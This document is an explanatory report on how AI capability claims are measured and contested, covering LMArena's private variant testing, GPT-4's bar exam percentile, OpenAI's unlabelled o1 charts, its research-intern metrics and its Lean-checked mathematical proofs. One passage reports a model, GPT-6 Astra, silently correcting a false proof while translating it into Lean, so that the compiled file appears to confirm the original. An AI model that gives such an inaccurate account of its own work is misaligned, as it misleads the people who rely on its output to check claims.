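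After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. AINews reports that Meta called it a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

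LMArena then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The published battles showed how the earlier-ranked version wrote, but not how much of its success came from style, since a longer answer may also be a better one. They also didn't show how many other versions Meta had tried.

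### Counting the private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported a count of unpublished variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others were at Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the University of Waterloo, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere and the Allen Institute both have models on the leaderboard.

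The paper discloses Cohere's involvement and explains that the study grew out of it. Cohere had noticed that one of its models seemed to appear in few battles and asked the organisers about it in November 2024. During those discussions it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants. As a competitor, Cohere has an obvious interest in criticising the leaderboard, but its position also gave the team data that most outsiders could not get.

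| Data | How the team got it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 million battles, April 2023 to January 2025 | LMArena's public releases, plus 43,729 battles that LMArena gave Cohere because its models took part | Changes in what users ask |
| Ratings and battle counts for 243 models, January 2024 to April 2025 | Old copies of the public leaderboard | Each developer's share of the data |
| 197,217 prompts, November 2024 to April 2025 | Requests that the Arena sent to Cohere's models | How often prompts recur |
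| 5,864 battles, January to March 2025 | A script that used the site about 150 times a day | Private variants, and how often each model appears |

LMArena leaves private variants out of the battles it releases, so only the script could find them. The script asked both models in a battle "Who are you?" and recorded their answers. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

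Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

Asking a model who made it can produce a wrong answer. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Most of the Meta variants named Meta or its Llama models repeatedly, in one case 73 times, but two of the 27 gave only one such answer. Two names can also belong to the same model, as Cohere showed by submitting identical copies of its own. The count of 27 could therefore be too high, or too low if the script missed some variants, but LMArena did not dispute it in its reply. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

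### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The chance that luck adds less than 15 points to any one rating is 93.3%. The chance that this holds for all ten is 0.933^10, or 50%. So there is an even chance that the top variant's rating is at least 15 points too high. On average it is 15.4 points too high, and the excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

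| Equally good variants | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in the best rating (points) | 0 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N is the number of variants. It gives 21.5 points for ten variants. They present this as the expected value, but it is an upper bound.

Gaining 15 points raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to only 52%, but it can change the model's rank considerably. In the October 2026 table, 15 more points would have moved the tenth-place model, which had 1494, up to second.

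To correct for this, a reader has to know how many variants the company tested. Nobody can work that out from the published rating and votes, because a company publishes the results of one model whether it tested one variant or 27. Refitting the Bradley-Terry model to the released battles doesn't help, since the battles of the rejected variants are missing. Singh and colleagues could count the variants only because they collected their own data while the variants were still on the site. Readers of OpenAI's released mathematics have the same difficulty finding out how many attempts failed.

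#### When the variants really differ

In practice, a company's variants aren't equally good. Suppose it tests 50 whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, for a standard error of 6.3 points. The top variant will score about 47 points above the average. Only about four of those points are luck, which more votes would remove. The other 43 or so would remain, because Arena voters do prefer that variant.

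Much of the advantage from private testing may therefore come from finding the variant that Arena voters like best, which a company with a single submission can't do. That variant may not be the best for other uses. According to The Logic, Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst had previously said that the Arena doesn't show whether models suit the businesses Cohere sells to.

Cohere tried private testing itself. Two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Their margins were about ±21 points, so if these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions is just over twice its standard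 error, which suggests that they differed in quality, at least to Arena voters.

### Who gets the users' prompts

The Arena is also a source of training data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the Arena sends. If someone else hosts the model, the developer can ask LMArena for 20% of the data from the model's battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download under certain conditions, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

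One reason is that some models appear far more often than others. On its busiest sampled day, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of 100 battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 5 of 151. Comparing busiest days favours large developers, because a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high count. This selection effect, which also applies to the ratings, can't explain a tenfold difference. A better explanation is that the Arena shows new models more often, and GPT-4.5's busiest day was the day after its release.

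The Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the others.

Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, giving each the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

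| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Any data resembling ordinary chat might have produced some of this gain, because the rest of the training mix included mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. A fairer control would have replaced the Arena data with conversations from another source.

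### LMArena's reply

LMArena thanked the team for its feedback but disputed most of the findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | LMArena's answer | What public evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Open models get little of the data | Their share was 40.9%, not 8.8% | Nearly everything. The low figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones gives 38.6% |
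| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | The part due to luck, but not how much real variants differ |
| Identical models get different scores | The difference was within the margins of error | Everything. LMArena is right |
| Large companies get special treatment | Anyone can test as many variants as capacity allows | The approximate number of tests, but not who knew about the option or was refused |
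| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena published its rules on 1 March 2024 | What the rules said, but not what LMArena told each company |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not human votes | What the experiment measured, but not its effect on Arena ratings |

The two sides disagree less about luck than they seem to. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives an excess of 17.7 points. The exact expected value is 14.3, not far from LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues' 100-point claim came from a simulation with variants of different quality. The main text of a revised version of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. A gain of 50 points implies a spread of about 27 points between variants. LMArena has the private scores,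 so it could check whether that spread is realistic, and it could publish the scores without naming the companies.

LMArena also argued that selection bias disappears as new votes come in. This is true of the part of the bias that comes from luck, but that part shrinks slowly if the rating still includes the votes from private testing. Half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old ones.

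LMArena responded to the claim of special treatment by saying that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This comparison leaves out Meta, for which the script found 43. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the 2024 rules had not made this clear.

### What has changed since

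After the Maverick episode, LMArena said it would update its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said it would also mark retired models clearly and label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The provisional label would still let developers benefit from selecting their best variant. A developer that tested exactly ten identical variants, with 2,000 votes each, would gain about 12 points on average and get no label. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every variant's score, but LMArena's plans included neither. In August 2026, the reply was still on the company's renamed site, Arena, with the changes worded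 as plans.

LMArena has become a business. In January 2026, it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). It sells evaluations to AI companies and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it also ranks. This gives it a commercial reason to keep the scores of unsuccessful variants private, though it is not evidence that LMArena favours these companies.

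## OpenAI's bar exam percentile and unlabelled charts

Chatbot Arena publishes votes and ratings that outsiders can refit. OpenAI has released much less data to support some of its well-known claims. In March 2023 it announced a percentile for GPT-4's bar exam result, and in September 2024 it published two charts of its o1 model with no numbers on one axis. In September 2026 it said it had an automated research intern, citing charts based on its staff's private conversations with AI agents.

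### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the bottom 10%. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that this gain of 80 percentile points was far larger than GPT-4's gain on any other test.

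Law professors Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito had given GPT-4 the bar exam with Pablo Arredondo of the legal technology company Casetext, according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). They used the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states share. It has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives GPT-4's score as 297, while OpenAI's report gives 298.

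#### One score, several percentiles

A score's percentile depends on the group of people it is compared with. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that approximate conversions from the February sittings of the Illinois exam put the score close to the 90th percentile. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below the average candidate. Martínez therefore compared the score with other groups, using figures from a July sitting in Illinois and national statistics from the body that writes the exam.

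| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written part |
|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | Not given |
| All July takers in Illinois | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is nearly the same in every row. An invented example shows how much the mix of candidates affects its percentile. Suppose GPT-4 outscores 62% of first-time takers and 92% of repeat takers. If 80 of every 100 candidates are first-timers, it outscores 68% of the whole group. If only 20 are, it outscores 86%.

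GPT-4's percentile falls again when only people who passed are counted. If a quarter of a group fails and GPT-4 outscores all of them, then beating 62% of the group means beating (62 − 25)/75, or 49%, of those who passed.

The July figure for Illinois comes from a table of real results, but the estimates for first-time takers and for people who passed needed assumptions about how scores are distributed. With a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the usual approach is to assume a normal distribution, so that the percentile of a score x is

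Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. On such a curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the group's mean, and the 62nd is only 0.31 above it. Martínez describes his assumptions as conservative. The estimate of 62 could still be off by several points, but a few points would not bring it near 90.

According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told lawyers in New York that the fairest comparison was probably with first-time takers, or with people who had passed if the percentile was meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Comparing it with everyone who sat the exam in July is also reasonable. The February group is the hardest to defend, because a reader who hears "the top 10% of test takers" will not imagine mostly people who have already failed.

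Martínez posted his first version in May 2023, two months after the launch. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

#### Who marked the essays?

Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024) reported that Martínez also questioned the score itself. He did not dispute the multiple-choice half, which has an answer key, and he got the same score when he reran it. He also found that showing GPT-4 worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised its score significantly, while changing the randomness of its answers made no significant difference.

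The score on the written half depends on who marks it. Official graders train on common guidelines and mark each essay relative to others from the same sitting, and examiners then scale the results. The researchers marked GPT-4's essays themselves, using sample good answers as a guide. Their marks may have been too high or too low, and nobody can reliably convert them to the official scale. Martínez had to base the essay percentiles in the table on those marks, so the percentiles are also less certain than they look.

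The uncertainty barely weakens the claim that GPT-4 passed. Arizona's pass mark of 273 was among the highest, and GPT-4's score of 297 would have met it even if the essays had received 24 points too many.

Martínez notes that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. More accurate percentiles can't correct for this difference, so they leave open whether a pass shows that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer.

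### Two charts without numbers

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other plots accuracy against inference compute, the compute the model uses while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

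#### What the missing numbers hide

A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ C,

where C is compute and b is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase. Suppose a reader measures C in an unknown unit that equals k FLOP. Then

a + b log₁₀(kC) = (a + b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C.

The unknown k changes the starting level but not b, so a reader who knows how far apart the powers of ten are can recover the slope. That reader can also work out that one point represents 30 times as much compute as another, but not how much compute either represents.

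Tick marks can give the spacing even without labels. On a logarithmic axis, the gaps between 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 shrink in a fixed pattern, which starts again at each power of ten. But finding k still requires one labelled tick, even with exact coordinates like those researchers have recovered from vector figures.

The slope also shows how quickly returns diminish. If accuracy rises by 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, every extra point needs about 8% more compute than the last. If it rises by only 15 points, every extra point needs about 17% more. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the straight stretch as part of an S-curve and warns that o1's scaling is hard to tell apart from brute force.

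#### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord, who had proposed the half-life rule for AI agents, used the o1 charts to compare the effects of more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. He read both compute axes as covering almost exactly two powers of ten. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. He judged the second slope to be almost exactly half the first, so reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to achieve what inference achieved with a 100-fold one.

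Small errors in reading the slope produce large errors in the compute multiple. If accuracy rises from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute, the slope is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord also used a chart from the launch video of o3, o1's successor, on which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. That slope, 15.5 points per tenfold increase, gives a multiple of about 7,400. These estimates are close enough for a rule of thumb, and all are far above 100.

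Ord also checked his rule by comparing successive models. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3's performance, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it used for GPT-5, so this comparison doesn't test the rule.

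Ord then considered a much bigger improvement, like the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each jump used about 100 times as much pre-training compute, the compute spent on learning to predict text. Earlier estimates suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, matching it with reinforcement learning would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. With the slope of 16.5 points, it would take about 285,000 times as much, which is still infeasible.

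#### Cheap at first

The charts can't show whether such increases are affordable, since that depends on absolute compute. Ord therefore had to assume a starting point, which was that reinforcement learning had added about 1% to o1's pre-training compute. If r is reinforcement-learning compute as a share of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

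| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| Equal | 5.5 times as much |
| Ten times | 9.2 times as much |

The early gains therefore cost almost nothing. But a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, and concluded that the next tenfold increase would be the last cheap one. After that, he expected most progress from this kind of training to come from longer chains of thought, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

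His argument relies on assumptions that he couldn't test with the charts. He had reinforcement-learning curves only for AIME. He assumed that other companies' training scaled no better than OpenAI's because their models were about equally good, but a company can reach the same quality by spending more. He also treated the slope measured on o1 and o3 as a lasting property of reinforcement learning, although developers may have learned to do it more efficiently.

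#### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with much of this but disputed how long the burden would last. It called the data on reinforcement-learning scaling thin and thought it likely that methods had become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argued that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found the same in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using historical prices for benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. If prices fell fivefold a year, the fall would offset a 30-fold increase in the inference needed for an ability in just over two years.

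This answers part of Ord's worry, because a customer who can wait will pay much less for today's abilities. But the newest abilities may still be expensive each time they appear.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raised another problem, which is that models also use more compute because they now take on larger tasks. In a related analysis, Redwood Research estimated that a task at a model's 50% time horizon costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. If so, a rising cost per task is poor evidence that AI labour is becoming unaffordable.

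Epoch AI's objection about efficiency is the strongest of these because it concerns the slope itself. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same charts for a recent model, on several benchmarks and with numbers on the axes.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI used this term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

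The measurements came from OpenAI staff's conversations with coding agents. Readers noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration* that OpenAI had drawn a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It reported that success rates had generally risen at several levels of difficulty, but that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

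#### Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam drew a much less impressive number from OpenAI's chart of success with and without help. He reported that agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without intervention, and estimated that their unaided success rate fell to 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. He also found July's results similar to the average for the whole period, so he saw little sign of growth.

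Extrapolating from METR's time horizons, Naam expected GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to have an 80% horizon of about four hours, or 16 times as long. He acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI's researchers choose their own tasks, and a classifier estimates the lengths, while METR timed people on many of its tasks.

The evidence for a flat trend is weaker than the evidence for a short horizon. As one reply on LessWrong explained, the chart with the intervention rates combines all seven months, so it can't show a monthly trend by itself. The average may also be close to July's value, even if progress was fast, because later months may supply more of the conversations. Suppose success rises steadily from 20% in January to 50% in July, while the number of conversations doubles every month. July then supplies about half of the sample and the overall average is about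 45%, so a reader comparing that average with July's rate might think that little had changed. OpenAI did report rapidly growing use, but it didn't give the number of sampled conversations for each month.

Naam's 15-minute figure and OpenAI's claim about an intern can both be right because they describe different things. Naam measured how long agents can work without help at a high success rate, while OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction and sets no success rate. An intern who needs correcting several times a day may still complete a three-day project. But the longest tasks for which OpenAI discusses success take four to eight hours, less than the "few days" in its definition.

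#### A second set of numbers

On 18 November, OpenAI published an update with success rates for agents working on their own. Readers can use these rates to check whether a horizon can look flat at 80% while success on longer tasks rises quickly. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's. The last two come from a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, drawn through each month's two success rates. The curve places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

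| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold, because the October curve is flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short ones would have changed little. The last row is only a rough guide, since it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. Even so, OpenAI and Naam could reasonably describe similar data as rapid progress or as hardly any. The 80% horizon matters more for an agent that works alone through a long chain of tasks, but a researcher who checks each result and can discard the failures gains a good deal from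 the improvement at 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the new data to estimate OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He read a similar chart from Google as showing about nine minutes. Google's chart gives the short horizon some support from a second company, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

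OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in the tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. If researchers switched from delegating equal numbers of each to delegating four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would hide real progress.

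#### What would decide it

The update doesn't release the individual results, and OpenAI could hardly publish its researchers' conversations. A table of counts would reveal much less and still let outsiders refit the curves. It would need the number of attempts and successes for each month, task type and range of lengths, separately for tasks with and without human help. Several other pieces of information would answer questions that the counts can't:

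- The success rate on tasks of two to five days, together with the rate OpenAI requires of an intern, would test the September claim directly.
- Researchers' own verdicts on a random sample of tasks would show how often the classifier mistakes a failure for a success. Their time estimates would show whether its 15-minute tasks really take 15 minutes.
- Running an old and a new model on the same set of past tasks would separate better agents from changes in delegation.

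The last of these needs new runs inside OpenAI. An outside organisation could do them if OpenAI gave it access, and METR recently examined Anthropic's internal data on a similar question. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind that conclusion, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Noahpinion notes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that readers who can't see the data have to guess how much of the report to believe.

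## OpenAI's released mathematics

Anyone with enough expertise can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, whereas readers of OpenAI's charts about its research intern could not check the underlying conversations. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of proofs, many in a form that a computer can also check. But a correct proof may still repeat an old result, or prove something other than the claim in its title.

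### Ten problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had posted a similar claim, deleted his too and acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

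The solutions were correct, but the claim misstated who had solved the problems, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake. The model's search was still useful, since an old solution can be hard to find if its author used different terms.

A milder version of the problem occurred in 2026. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on open problems that, according to OpenAI, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. They objected to how the paper credited earlier progress, but did not say that the problems had already been solved.

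### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can.

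The main theorem in OpenAI's paper is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its top speed grow without limit as time approaches 1. The fluid's total energy stays finite throughout.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. OpenAI claimed the two in which an outside force may act on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people mean the unforced versions when they talk about the problem, so readers of a headline such as "Navier–Stokes solved" may think the theorem proves more than it does. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown without an outside force.

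### What a Lean check establishes

OpenAI also released a version of its proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms. If the whole file passes, the formal statement follows from those axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

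People still have to check that the formal statement says what its title says. Here is an invented example:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun _ => ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. According to the title, there are infinitely many such pairs, which is a famous conjecture. But the statement is only that for every number n there is a pair of twin primes, which need not be larger than n. The proof uses 3 and 5 for every n, and Lean accepts it. Replacing `∃ p : ℕ` with `∃ p > n` would state the real conjecture, and this proof would then fail.

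Definitions can cause subtler errors. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can mean something different in Lean.

Even specialists often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, had 3,604 statements and 511 merged corrections by October 2026.

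A reader must also check for gaps and extra assumptions. The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* therefore accepts only solutions with no `sorry` and no axioms beyond three standard ones. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this check takes seconds once the file has compiled.

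The checking software could also contain errors, though the chance is remote. According to CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository has instructions for rebuilding the Navier–Stokes proof and checking it independently. Outsiders can also compare OpenAI's formal statement of the problem with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which has separate formal versions of all four official statements.

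A proof checker can't show whether a result is new. Lean, for example, would have accepted a translation of any of the old solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and found that they were different proofs.

They began with a small example, the claim that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model silently used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the file compiled might have concluded that the original proof was right.

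They then found two mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation whose solution φ depends on a given function F. Bounding the first m derivatives of φ takes m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper but m + 5 in the Lean version.

Both numbers work because each leads to a finite sum. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a point k on a two-dimensional grid. With m + 4 derivatives under control, the size of wave k falls at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply it by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. The number of grid points at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^−3 = r^−2, which is finite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and ends with |k|^−4, which also has a finite sum.

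The second mismatch is larger. The paper and the Lean file bound an effect of pressure by different amounts, using different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result that the Lean check doesn't cover, such as the paper's m + 4 bound.

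Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible text written in ordinary mathematical language. A person can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as these researchers did.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. By the next day, it had withdrawn three because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, or roughly 156 of 372 if each family has one main result.

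The most detailed outside survey is by Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University examined 38 of the most prominent families, using a separate AI reading for each. The initial reading labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 families and only a companion result in another five, which leaves 14 with neither. Here are some of the claims and their status on 11 October:

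| Claim | Lean proof of the headline result |
|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture: for certain puzzles, it is hard even to tell nearly solvable ones from hopeless ones | Yes |
| Two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps | Yes |
| Fractions approximate π no better than they approximate a typical number | Yes |
| Mahler conjecture, on the volumes of convex shapes and their duals | Symmetric shapes only |
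| The Riemann zeta function and related functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Labelled yes, but only partly inspected |
| No algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| A four-dimensional set with a unit line segment in every direction has dimension 4 (Kakeya) | No |

Xie did not compile any of the Lean files or set out to certify the proofs, so the survey is a guide to what needs checking.

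#### Manuscripts with Lean proofs

For these results, a computer can check most of the logic, so an outside mathematician can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. This review is much less work than refereeing a 200-page proof, but it is still necessary. According to Xie, the repository's catalogue marked the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked".

OpenAI arranged an outside review of a later result. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its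 members said they did not claim to fully understand.

The committee's approval covers only half of the Millennium problem, and the other half, the mass gap, remains open. Choosing the right formal statement was also difficult, since Reservoir lists its own attempt at the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and "not a valid target".

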